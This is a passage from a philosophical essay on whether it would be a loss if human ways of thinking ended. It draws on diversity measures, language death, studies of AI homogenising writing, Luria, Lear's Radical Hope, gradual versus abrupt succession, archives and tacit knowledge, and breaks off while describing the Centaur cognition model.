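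Measures based only on distance cannot explain why it matters that the missing minds are human. Suppose we replace humans with a strange new successor that is also 10 from the other two. The total is 16 again and the widest gap is 10 again, and any other such measure would also be unchanged. Weitzman accepts this limit. He says people who want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often really mean that it is beautiful or majestic, which is a value we can add separately. If we still regret the loss of human thinking after the successor has arrived, we must be attached to something other than variety, such as the existing valuable thing that Cohen wanted to cherish.

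### What disappears with a language

Frick compared humanity to a language to show that humanity has final value. The loss of languages is also the closest studied case we have of ways of thinking dying out. Linguists expect a large share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages to fall out of use this century.

Linguists say that much is lost when a language dies, including names for plants and their uses, jokes and poems that don't translate, and evidence of what a human language can be like. The linguist Ken Hale's favourite example was Damin, a ceremonial language used by initiated Lardil men on Mornington Island in northern Australia. It had a couple of hundred words at most, but its speakers could discuss almost anything because each word covered a family of ideas. Ordinary Lardil has many pronouns, while Damin had only two, one for "me" and one for everybody else. Damin was a remarkable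 intellectual achievement, and its last fluent users have died.

It is less certain whether a way of thinking dies with its language. Dong and Yakura treat people's native languages as a sign of deeper differences in how they think, but some of the research they cite supports this only weakly. In 2001 the psychologist Lera Boroditsky reported that Mandarin speakers were more inclined than English speakers to think of time as running vertically, but several later teams could not reproduce the result. A 2011 experiment found that people suggested different remedies for crime when a text described it as a beast rather than a virus. This shows that metaphors can influence reasoning, but everyone in the experiment read English, so it did not test whether speakers of different languages think differently.

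There is better evidence that language affects how people think about directions. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in Queensland, usually say that a cup is north of a plate rather than to the left of it, so they have to keep track of where north is. In one experiment, people looked at a row of objects, turned round, and laid out the same row on another table. Guugu Yimithirr speakers tended to keep the northern object at the northern end, while Dutch speakers tended to keep the left-hand object on the left. But critics found that English speakers' answers depended partly on what landmarks they could see, and that speakers of a Mayan language with a similar system could solve left-right puzzles well when the task required it. A language seems to shape what people habitually pay attention to without preventing them from thinking in other ways.

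A way of thinking can also outlast the language that went with it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes research in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Very few Menominee children now grow up speaking Menominee as their first language, so the habit must be passing from parents to children in some other way.

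All this means that the death of a language reduces variety in thinking less than people sometimes suppose. The loss in B could still be large, because someone who switches from Welsh to English keeps a human body, memory and sense of humour, while B's minds may have none of these.

Speakers may also want to switch languages. When Hale and others called on linguists in 1992 to resist language loss, the phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied with a story about a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language in Kenya. The man's teenage sons spoke only Swahili. He smiled as he said so, because he was proud that they had been to school, and Ladefoged didn't feel entitled to tell him he was wrong.

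Many such choices are less free than the Dahalo father's. Schools have punished children for speaking a minority language, and employers have refused to hire people who couldn't speak the dominant one. But we are assuming that nobody was coerced on the way to B, so his choice is a fair comparison. Even without coercion, each family can sensibly choose the bigger language for its children although most families would have liked the old one to survive. The father's right to choose doesn't mean that there was nothing to regret, and a linguist could respect his decision and still be sorry about it.

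The story does limit what we can demand for the sake of variety. It would be outrageous to keep the boys out of school so that the world could have one more language, and it would be just as wrong to stop people who one day want to change how they think so that the universe could have one more kind of mind. This is a better version of Shiller's point about fairness, because it concerns people who exist and have wishes of their own.

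### Whether AI is already making people think alike

Human thinking could also become less varied while humans are still doing it. In a review, Sourati and colleagues argue that language models favour common phrases and familiar ways of reasoning because they learn to predict likely text. People who rely on the models pick these up, and their writing then becomes training data for later models. Sourati and colleagues say that there are no long-term studies of how this affects people's reasoning.

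The evidence is strongest for style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three language models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but the texts became more alike in writing complexity, with variance generally falling by 21 to 50 per cent. Among the exceptions, one model seemed to make the scientific texts more varied when it only corrected grammar. The team also examined more than 778,000 real stories, news articles and abstracts. Variance fell in all three groups after ChatGPT's release, but in the news articles the amount of AI use did not predict the changes.

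Trends in real texts are easy to misread. Researchers often measure how similar texts are by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that some embeddings make longer texts look more alike regardless of their content. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of about the same length, they found the same jump in similarity, because answers had become longer. Sourati's team used a different measure, so this mistake may not affect its results.

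Experiments are more reliable, because researchers can decide who gets AI help. In one that Liu and Shu rechecked, writers who saw a single AI-generated idea wrote short stories that were more alike than those by writers who saw none. The original difference was 0.56 standard deviations, and the recheck found a smaller one, between 0.29 and 0.50. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six comparisons, with 1,017 participants, and found that ideas people produced with AI were less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but with so few comparisons the true figure could plausibly be from 0.40 to 1.33.

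Whether the AI supplies the idea or only the wording seems to matter a great deal. Dong and Yakura asked 644 people to invent metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. They scored each metaphor by its similarity to the average of the others, with 1 as a perfect match. Native English speakers averaged 0.42 without AI and 0.46 when AI offered them metaphors. When they thought of their own metaphor and the AI only helped explain it, they averaged 0.43, not a significant change. Independent judges thought the metaphors of people who received AI ideas were more apt and better explained. So each writer has a reason to accept the ideas even though the collection as a whole becomes less varied, much as each family has a reason to choose Swahili.

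Computer code shows a similar division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 entries to programming contests from 2019 to 2026. Programmers often choose an arbitrary number to start a random process, and by May 2026 nearly 92 per cent of the entries that set one used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The wording of the code became more alike overall, but the approaches showed no significant trend towards similarity. Contests with more AI-written code had slightly more similar approaches, so AI may have had some effect on them. Contestants also win by doing something their rivals haven't thought of, an incentive that most people who ask a chatbot for help don't have.

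Other findings are mixed or suggest the opposite. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), Inoshita, Omura and colleagues had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays in three ways. The essays lost 70 to 78 per cent of the variance in how their parts fitted together, but the range of perspectives in them grew. No students took part in the rewriting, so the study shows changes in essays, not in students' thinking. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), people saw AI ideas mixed with ideas from earlier participants, and their own ideas became more varied. People in groups also copy one another, and the AI ideas seem to have interrupted this.

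*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a study of 61 students, offers the closest thing to evidence about thought itself. Students who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks kept producing more similar ideas after they lost access to it. This would be worrying if it held up, but the sample is small. On present evidence, AI makes people's writing more uniform, and often their ideas too when it supplies them, but nobody has shown that people now reason more uniformly.

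The models are much less varied than we are. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human opinion essays with model-written ones on the same questions. In debates from the New York Times, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. Even when asked for more variety, a typical model produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found AI-generated ideas less diverse than human ones in all four studies it examined. Dong and Yakura gave three models the backgrounds of the real writers in their study, and even the most varied set of simulated metaphors was only about three-quarters as diverse as the metaphors people wrote without AI.

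This weakens Shiller's first reply as a forecast. If successors were only 1 apart instead of 6, two of them plus humans would score 11 on Weitzman's measure, and it would take 13 kinds of successor to exceed that score without humans. Shiller could fairly answer that today's models learn from much the same text, that nobody built them to differ from one another, and that a designer who wanted variety might do far better. But companies mostly want models that give good answers, and if that continues, even a dozen kinds of successor may differ only slightly from one another.

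### Levin's many kinds of mind

In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells and organs solve problems, hopes for a much more varied future. He thinks of humans and today's AIs as just two points in an enormous range of possible minds. He expects a future full of people with implants that give them new senses, robots built partly from human cells, and stranger beings. His ideal, which he calls "synthbiosis", is for very different beings to evolve together and benefit one another. He thinks this is possible because every such being has goals, can be damaged, and sees the world from a limited point of view.

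A world like this would be more varied than either B or a version of A with only humans in it. It corresponds to the collection that scores 28 in the earlier example, because it adds new minds without removing ours. Yet Levin also writes that if compassionate, creative beings who surpassed him in every way supplanted humanity, it would be the best long-term outcome he could hope for. He sees no reason for loyalty to bad backs, short lives and biases that evolved on the savannah, and says that most of us want our children to surpass us too. These hopes are compatible if he mainly wants the future to contain good lives. But then he values a wide range of minds only as long as the best lives happen to be varied, so his view doesn't secure a place for human thinking.

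Variety might not last in Levin's world even if nobody wanted to reduce it. Peoples who live side by side and learn from one another often end up with fewer languages, and minds that could share thoughts directly might converge much faster. Dong and Yakura mention research in which groups solved problems better when their members were only partly connected, because the members didn't all settle on the same answer too soon. For Levin's many kinds of mind to stay different, some may have to keep to themselves part of the time.

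## Gradual change, continuity and abrupt replacement

Human thinking could end by being replaced or by gradually changing into something else, as two languages of ancient Italy did. Etruscan disappeared when the Etruscans' descendants switched to Latin. Latin no longer has native speakers either, but nobody gave it up. Each generation of children spoke it a little differently from their parents, until their descendants were speaking Italian, French or Spanish, so it sounds odd to say that Latin died at all. We might lose less, or perhaps nothing, if human thinking slowly turned into the thinking of posthuman minds than if new minds took our place.

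### Llamas and heirs

Panickssery, who compares favouring humanity with favouring one's family, would accept a very slow transformation of the species, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the one after. Our evolution from apes was something like this. Panickssery contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. Admirable minds end up in charge in both cases, but the apes seem to have a future only when those minds descend from them.

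However, unlike our ancestors' children, the llamas are not the chimpanzees' offspring, learned nothing from them, and sterilised them without asking. If the chimpanzees had instead raised the llamas, taught them everything they knew, and then decided to have no more young, it would be much less clear that the llamas had robbed anyone.

Robin Hanson would say that the chimpanzees in this second story had descendants after all. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* uses the word as the general theory of natural selection does, where a thing's descendants are the later, similar things it causes to exist, which can go on to cause others. Genes are only one way of producing them. Humans have changed mainly through culture for hundreds of thousands of years, so a novelist who imitates an older one is literally the older one's descendant. Hanson considers AIs unusually worthy descendants because they are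 inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

One reader objected that instinct and tradition make people care about their grandchildren, and that calling an AI a descendant gives them no reason to care about it in the same way. Hanson himself thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit most from us, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. AIs might do well by these criteria if they lived alongside us, but not if they took all the room our grandchildren needed.

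Panickssery's and Hanson's standards could each be met even if no one went on thinking as humans do. B's minds would satisfy Hanson if they had learned everything they know from us, and Panickssery if they descended from us through a long line of parents who each approved of their children.

The speed of change matters less to Panickssery than one might expect. Panickssery thinks it might be fine for a computer to simulate a family and its descendants perfectly but enormously fast, and for the descendants to come out and repopulate the world, provided that everyone in between had really lived. Panickssery is less sure about editing oneself, gene by gene, into one's own distant descendant, but leans towards allowing it if one could reflect on and endorse each step. On this view, slow change is better than sudden change mainly because it leaves room for a chain of people who can approve of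 what comes next.

### Adding up the small steps

Someone who wanted to show that a gradual passage to B would involve no loss could argue as follows:

1. Each generation freely accepts that the next will think slightly differently.
2. A change that a generation freely accepts involves no loss worth regretting.
3. If no step in a series involves such a loss, the whole series involves none.
4. So if human thinking turned into B's thinking by such steps, we would have nothing to regret.

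The third premise is false if small losses add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation keeps 98 per cent of its parents' way of thinking. Hardly anyone would mourn the other 2 per cent. But after 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, only 13 per cent of our way of thinking would be left, and after 200 generations less than 2 per cent. Similarly, a family that sells one acre of its farm each year may have a good reason for every sale, and the great-grandchildren can still regret the loss of the farm.

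Human thinking could end gradually, even if no generation differed much from its parents. A defender might reply that we could then never say when it had ended. Finneron-Burns raises a similar puzzle about how many people it takes to make up humanity, and compares it to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. But if a heap is removed one grain at a time, we can see that it has gone without knowing which grain made the difference.

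The second premise relies too heavily on acceptance. By the time the sixtieth generation approves of the sixty-first, its own standards have already changed many times. A vegetarian might start eating fish on holiday, then chicken when he is a guest, and thirty years later own a steakhouse. He was comfortable with every step, but at twenty he would have been appalled by the result. This doesn't prove that he went wrong, since an eighteenth-century slave owner would also have been appalled by his descendants' views on slavery, and they were right. How much acceptance counts depends on why people gave it. Descendants who changed their minds because they learned something have a better claim to our approval than those who let a skill lapse because a machine was cheaper.

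Acceptance at each step is still good evidence that nobody wronged anyone. Gradual change can also spare people a great deal of grief because, unlike Scheffler's infertile generation, every generation has heirs who are nearly like itself. A poet's grandchildren would still read her poems, even if their own grandchildren found them a little strange. But the fact that the change was gradual doesn't show that B lacks nothing.

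### How fast thinking can change

Human thinking has already changed a great deal, so we should be able to learn something from the past about what people lose when it changes and whether they miss it. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tried to observe such a change as it happened. *The Making of Mind* describes two expeditions he led in the early 1930s to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the state was collectivising farms and opening schools. He compared illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves with people who had joined the new economy. These included collective farm workers who had taken short courses, and women at a teachers' school who had studied for two or three years. His team talked with people for hours in tea houses and around campfires, and presented the tests as riddles.

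In one test, people were asked to sort skeins of coloured wool. The uneducated women, many of them excellent weavers, called one green the colour of mulberry leaves in summer and another the colour of young peas. Many refused to group similar shades because every skein was different. People with some education used general colour names and sorted the wool easily.

In another, Luria showed a peasant called Rakmat pictures of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and asked which three belonged together. Rakmat said that all four did, because tools are no use without wood. When Luria said that another man had left out the log, Rakmat guessed that the man had plenty of firewood.

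Luria also told people that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager said that he had only ever seen a black bear, that "We always speak only of what we see," and that Luria should ask someone who had been there. Luria found that villagers like him reasoned very well about things they knew, but would not reason from a stranger's statement. People with a little schooling gave the expected answer at once. Luria concluded that the organisation of thinking can change in a few years if society changes sharply enough.

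According to Glozman, in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, colleagues often advised Luria to repeat the study 40 years later. He saw no point, because he thought education must have levelled out the differences by then. If he was right, the older way of thinking had largely ended within one lifetime.

The American scholar Walter Ong drew on Luria's interviews in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) to argue that writing restructures consciousness. People who cannot write anything down have to think in memorable, repetitive patterns, and they stay close to concrete situations. Writing frees them to analyse and abstract. Ong also thought that some of the finest oral poetry became impossible once people were used to writing. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology places Ong in a line of scholars who linked literacy to consciousness in this way, and says that from the 1980s anthropologists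 turned to studying how particular communities use writing.

Luria's interviews cannot show that writing made the difference, because his subjects learned to read while also going to school and taking up new kinds of work. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, and 20 to 25 per cent of the men could use it. They learned it from one another, without professional teachers, and used it mainly for letters and records. Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. Schooling improved performance at sorting and reasoning, but people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read at all.

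Literacy did have narrower effects, which matched how the Vai used it. Men who wrote letters were much better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it. Vai script has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Experienced readers were also better at understanding sentences that a speaker had broken into separate syllables. Scribner and Cole concluded that particular practices produce particular skills, and that there is no good evidence for a great divide between oral and literate minds.

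The psychologist Michael Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English translation of Luria's book on the expeditions, suggests that even the schooled peasants had learned to apply a mode of thought they already had to an unfamiliar sort of question, rather than acquiring a new one. Some of Luria's interviews support this. Several unschooled people first refused to say whether cotton could grow in cold, damp England, but after much discussion they agreed that, going by the interviewer's words, it couldn't. They could evidently draw the conclusion, even if they found the request strange.

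It is therefore hard to say that Rakmat's way of thinking has disappeared. We can easily follow his reasoning, and a carpenter packing for a job still puts the saw with the wood. But a community in which this was the obvious way to sort things may have disappeared, along with the weavers' fine attention to colour and the villager's reluctance to make claims about bears he hadn't seen. These were real merits, but the weavers' great-granddaughters probably don't miss them, and an outsider who mourns them on their behalf may be romanticising a life that kept women isolated and most people illiterate.

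Scribner and Cole recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Most of us can recite very little, and hardly anyone minds. This may be because we gained more than we lost, or because we judge the change by readers' standards. The Vai results make the second explanation less likely, because learning to read does not seem to fundamentally change how someone judges. B's minds would be further from us than we are from Socrates or Rakmat, so our contentment with past changes is much weaker evidence about theirs.

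### Acts that stop making sense

The Crow people of what is now Montana lost something more basic than a skill when they gave up hunting buffalo and settled on a reservation near the end of the nineteenth century, under pressure from the United States government. Many of them survived, but their chief, Plenty Coups, said decades later that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around this remark. In an interview for the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant. He wanted to work out what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true.

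Lear's answer depends on the Crow practice of counting coups. A warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and defend that spot to the death. After war between the tribes ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did could qualify as counting coups. Charles Taylor repeats Lear's comparison with a restaurant in his review in The New York Review of Books. You can't have a buffalo burger if the last buffalo is dead, but if restaurants no longer exist, you can't even order one.

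Taylor thinks this is hard for us to imagine because our lives have many separate parts. A violinist who could never perform again would suffer badly, but she could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a teacher. Among the Crow, war and hunting gave meaning to nearly everything else, including children's names, women's honours and the content of prayers. One Crow woman said afterwards, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Lear describes what happened as the loss of a point of view, because the Crow no longer had the concepts to tell their own story.

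Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear runs together two kinds of loss. An old way of life may become impossible, as when a husband dies and his widow still longs for him. It may also become unintelligible, as when you fall out of love, can no longer see what you saw in the person, and would be embarrassed to have them back. Dreyfus argues that both of Lear's restaurant examples are about impossibility, since people could easily feel nostalgic for restaurants. His own example of unintelligibility is a devoted eater of buffalo burgers who becomes a crusading vegetarian and is disgusted that anyone ever ordered one. He asks which kind of loss Plenty Coups had in mind when he buried his coup stick in the grave of the unknown soldier.

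Dreyfus's distinction explains much of the difference between an abrupt and a gradual transition to B. The last humans would be like the widow if new minds replaced us suddenly. But if human thinking changed slowly enough, no generation would be bereaved, and descendants who no longer thought like us would be more like people who had fallen out of love. Their lack of regret would make the change easier to bear, but they would not be the best judges of whether human ways of thinking were worth having.

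Diamond's article "Losing Your Concepts" (1988) helps explain how people could lose part of a way of thinking and still have all the facts. She holds that having a concept requires being able to take part in the life in which people use it, as well as being able to sort things under it. An anthropologist could state exactly when a Crow warrior had counted coups without seeing a planted stick as a reason to stand and die. B's minds might likewise define a joke or a funeral perfectly and have no use for either.

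People may not notice this kind of loss. Bridget Clarke attributes this idea to Niklas Forsberg in her review of *Language Lost and Found*, his book about the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. Murdoch thought that modern people had lost much of the moral vocabulary they needed to see beyond themselves. The idea of unnoticed loss is easy to abuse, because anyone can accuse contented people of having lost something they can no longer see. Some concepts also deserve to go. Few of us would want to recover the full force that "illegitimate" once had when said of a child.

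According to Just's review of *Cora Diamond on Ethics*, David Cerbone starts from Diamond's article and argues that we may be unable to lose certain concepts, such as hope, as long as we are human. If Cerbone is right, the Crow could lose the concept of a warrior's honour and still share concepts like hope with their ancestors and with us. B's minds could be the first to lose concepts that every human culture has shared.

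Plenty Coups himself relied on hope, which he based on a dream. The dream predicted the end of the old life but promised that the Crow would survive if they learned to listen as the chickadee does. He encouraged them to farm, sent young people to university, and led delegations to Washington that kept large territories in Crow hands. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull, by contrast, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear calls Plenty Coups's hope radical because it was for a good future that Plenty Coups did not yet have the concepts to understand.

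Plenty Coups's hope turned out to be reasonable in a way he could not have foreseen. More than a century after the Crow moved to the reservation, the Crow curator Nina Sanders spent a difficult year organizing an exhibition with the Field Museum in Chicago. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear, who was there, thinks nobody in the old warrior culture could have understood this as counting coups, but that Plenty Coups would have seen the point if he had lived to see it.

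A successionist could argue that we should have the same radical hope about our successors, who may enjoy goods we have no words for. But Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would survive as a people, and a Crow leader used a Crow concept to recognise what Sanders had done. We could say that our hope had come true only if our successors took up some of our concepts in the same way. The example also suggests that Panickssery should not ask for too much endorsement. Plenty Coups could trust later generations, but he couldn't have approved of each step they took, because he would not have understood it.

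### Planning to become something else

The small steps so far have had no overall plan. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, asks whether we should aim for posthumanity from the start. Parents who edited their children's genes could, over a very long time, produce a population that could no longer interbreed with ours, which would make it a new species by a common biological test. Rueda constructs a principle that would make this a duty, then argues against it. The principle extends Savulescu's procreative beneficence from couples to all of humanity, requiring us to direct enhancement towards posthuman lives substantially more valuable than ours. Like Shiller's argument, it leads to human extinction.

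One of Rueda's objections is that many people would refuse to take part in the transition, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, perhaps with one group dominating the other. This is also a problem for the small-steps argument, because a generation rarely accepts anything unanimously. Some parents would want children who thought as they did, and a majority that had come to see unenhanced birth as cruel might forbid it. A defender of the principle could welcome a mixed world, but Rueda points out that the principle's goal is complete replacement.

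Rueda also thinks the plan would be unfair to the generations in between. They would endure social conflict and spend money that could have gone to fighting poverty or climate change, while the benefits would go to posthumans who might never exist, for example if an asteroid ended the project halfway. Unplanned change is less unfair in this way, since parents who remove a disease from their child's genes do it for the child. Panickssery makes a related point about valuing one's children apart from their capacity to produce grandchildren.

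Finally, posthumans may not value what we tried to give them. Bostrom answers that we can start from things we already value, such as intelligence and health. Rueda replies that transhumanists themselves say we cannot imagine posthuman capacities, just as a chimpanzee cannot imagine ours. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with their own well-being and arrange their extinction in favour of something better still. If every species should make way for a better one, no way of thinking would have a secure place, including the posthuman one.

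The first two objections are good reasons not to start such a programme, but they don't count against B, because the test case excludes those harms. Rueda's point about side effects applies more widely. Someone who supports enhancement for the good of each child may regard a new species as a foreseen but unintended result. Rueda thinks that anyone who cares about the far future has to take that result into account, even if each decision leading to it was sensible.

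### What has to continue

Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity can help identify what a gradual change might preserve. She thinks that if a catastrophe left only one man and one woman, who could feed themselves but not rebuild the population, human beings would still exist but humanity would be over. She says the same of a world in which everyone's life is wretched. So on her view, human bodies are necessary but not sufficient for humanity to exist.

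She also compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. The comparison leaves open how similar the new trees must be. If foresters replaced each dead oak with a slightly different tree until only pines were left, there would have been a forest throughout, but the oak wood would be gone. Finneron-Burns remarks in a note that most scholars of existential risk would probably see nothing bad in our evolving into another species of *Homo* with greater capacities. Her own definition leaves unclear when a descendant's body would stop being human enough.

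The views differ in which kinds of continuity they ask for. "Psychological" here means that later minds still think in recognisably human ways.

| View | Biological | Cultural | Psychological | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery on acceptable change | Descent from us | Not required | Not required | By each generation |
| Hanson on descendants | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
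| Finneron-Burns on humanity | Human bodies | Some culture | Reason, but not a human style of it | Not required |
| Lear on radical hope | Not the issue | Old concepts in new forms | Enough to understand those concepts | By later members, looking back |
| The principle Rueda rejects | Descent from us | Not required | Not required | Not required |

B's minds could have every kind of continuity with us except the psychological kind, which the test case rules out. If they came from us by small steps, they would continue our tradition without thinking as we do. The creatures on another planet who happen to think exactly as we do would have no part in that tradition. If people care about both the tradition and the way we think, neither group would fully make up for the end of human thinking. Similarly, an Italian can say that Latin lives on in her own language, but someone who loved Latin for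 its grammar can still miss it.

Gradual change has another advantage over sudden replacement, as long as it doesn't go too far. A generation that regretted a step could try to reverse it while some members still thought in the old way. After those members died, their descendants would have to rely on whatever they had left behind.

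## What a record of human thought can and cannot keep

Suppose that a thousand years after the last human died, some of B's minds became curious about us. They could read in a library what people argued about, and watch an argument on film, but they would have no human to argue with. Some kinds of record preserve more of a way of thinking than others, so what these minds could learn would depend on what we had left behind.

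| What survives | What a later mind could recover | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Texts and artefacts | What people said, made and argued | Whatever everyone took for granted |
| Recordings of languages and practices | How people sounded and moved | What they would have said or done in a new situation |
| Behavioural data | What people chose in particular tasks | Their reasons, and most of life outside the tasks |
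| A computer model of human choice | Good guesses about choices nobody recorded | Perhaps the process that led to the choices |
| A preserved brain | Perhaps memories and skills, if anyone learns to read them | Any actual thinking |
| A running emulation of a brain | The thinking itself, if the copy is faithful | A body and other people, unless someone supplies them |
| A living community | Nearly everything, including skills nobody can describe | Older ways of thinking that the community has dropped |

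### Archives and letters

The oldest known human drawing, a pattern of crosshatched red triangles on a piece of rock from Blombos Cave in South Africa, is 73,000 years old. The artist's neighbours presumably knew what it was for, but according to Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations*, nobody can now tell whether it showed mountains, recorded a seal harvest or was drawn to pass the time.

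Writing keeps much more, if somebody can read it. Scholars could make little sense of Egyptian hieroglyphs until they had the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and in Greek, a language they already knew. Science News' *Dear Future Earthlings* suggests that people addressing the distant future could learn from the stone and from astronomers' attempts to contact extraterrestrials, which emphasise context.

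GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has tried to supply that context. On 2 February 2020 it copied every active public project, the work of nearly four million developers. The copy is stored on 188 reels of film, designed to last a thousand years, in a disused coal mine in the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* gives the purpose as preserving open-source software, "a hidden cornerstone of modern civilization". Every reel includes a guide in five languages. The vault also holds the full text of Wikipedia and a "Tech Tree", a selection of works that explain computers and the technologies behind them.

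Code is probably the easiest product of human thought to preserve, because anyone who builds a suitable computer can run it. But a reader in the far future who wondered why so many programs use the number 42 could look up the joke in Wikipedia and still not understand why people found it funny.

Some people now worry about how much of what we keep will be human work. In 2023, the British programmer John Graham-Cumming started Low-background Steel, a website that catalogues collections made before AI-generated text and images spread. It is named after steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, which makers of sensitive radiation detectors value because later steel contains traces of fallout. The site lists the Arctic Code Vault and a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, has saved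 more than a trillion dated copies of web pages since 1996, and doesn't try to keep machine-written pages out.

Graham-Cumming's catalogue is the safer source for studying how people wrote before AI, but it leaves out everything people have written since, including what they thought about AI. The Internet Archive has a great deal of this newer writing, mixed with machine-written text that future readers may be unable to distinguish from human work.

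People wrote most of this material for one another, with no thought of posterity. The Inheritance Protocol, a project founded by the technologist Olga Vox, asks people to write to posterity directly, with a memory, a warning, a blessing or a question. Vox told Hankins (*Inheritance Protocol*, 2026) that civilisations preserve their wars and monuments well but are much worse at preserving what it felt like to live in them. She also thinks that much of the body, ritual and unspoken knowledge is already lost by the time an AI learns about humanity from data. In one sample letter, an anonymous writer in Kyoto who had just been to a funeral advises anyone sitting with a dying person to stay close, leave the silences alone, and not correct the facts.

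A letter like this keeps something that hospital records would miss, but its author has chosen what to include. The Human Record, a small anonymous website, openly selects parables, proverbs and testimonies so that the future will learn about us from our best moments instead of our worst. Historians have reason to be wary of such selective records. Ancient Egyptian tomb inscriptions regularly say that the dead man gave bread to the hungry, which is better evidence of what Egyptians admired than of what they did. Cohen thought our faults were part of what made us the creatures we cherish. If he was right, a record without envy or pettiness would misdescribe what had been lost.

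### What people know but cannot say

The Kyoto letter gives good advice, but a reader who had never sat with a dying person still wouldn't know how close to sit, or when a silence had gone on too long. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. We can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Cyclists stay upright by steering into each wobble along a curve that depends on their speed, but few could state this rule, and memorising it wouldn't teach a beginner to ride.

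People pass on tacit knowledge by example and practice, so it can vanish even when its products survive. Polanyi pointed to the scientists who had used microscopes and chemistry to try to reproduce the violins that Stradivari, a man of little education, made routinely. At the Ise shrine in Japan, the knowledge has survived although the original buildings have not. Carpenters have rebuilt the main buildings about every 20 years for most of the past 13 centuries, and young carpenters learn the work beside people who did it last time.

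A documented language differs from a spoken one in much the same way. With a good grammar, a dictionary and some hours of recordings, B's minds could follow the stories and form correct sentences, but they could not ask anyone whether a new sentence sounded rude, or what to call something the speakers had never seen. Enthusiasts revived Cornish in the twentieth century, long after its last traditional speakers had died, largely from old plays and other texts. They borrowed from Breton and Welsh to fill gaps in the vocabulary and argued for decades about spelling. But they already knew how to greet a neighbour or tease a friend because they did it in English every day, whereas B's minds might have to learn this from the record too.

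A written record, though, can keep features of a language that its speakers lose over time. Italian speakers have dropped nearly all of Latin's case endings, but all of them can still be found in a Latin grammar.

B's minds might recover more than Polanyi would lead us to expect. His point was about what people can put into words, but a skill nobody can describe may still leave traces in what people do. Most English speakers can't explain why they say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", yet language models learned the right order from examples. With enough film of people at deathbeds, a very clever mind might work out when to speak and when to keep quiet. It would then have the skill, but might have learned it in a way no human does. Psychologists have had a similar argument about a model called Centaur.

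### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to build one model that could predict what people would do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 existing experiments into plain text by hand. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts, and the transcript gives the instructions, each choice and its payout.

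The team then took Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, and trained it further on the transcripts. They left the original model unchanged and adjusted only some added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size. The training scored only predictions of the human responses, so the model learned to predict what people did and not how experimenters word their instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

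For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, the unmodified Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks 0.56. These averages are equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent every time for Centaur, 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

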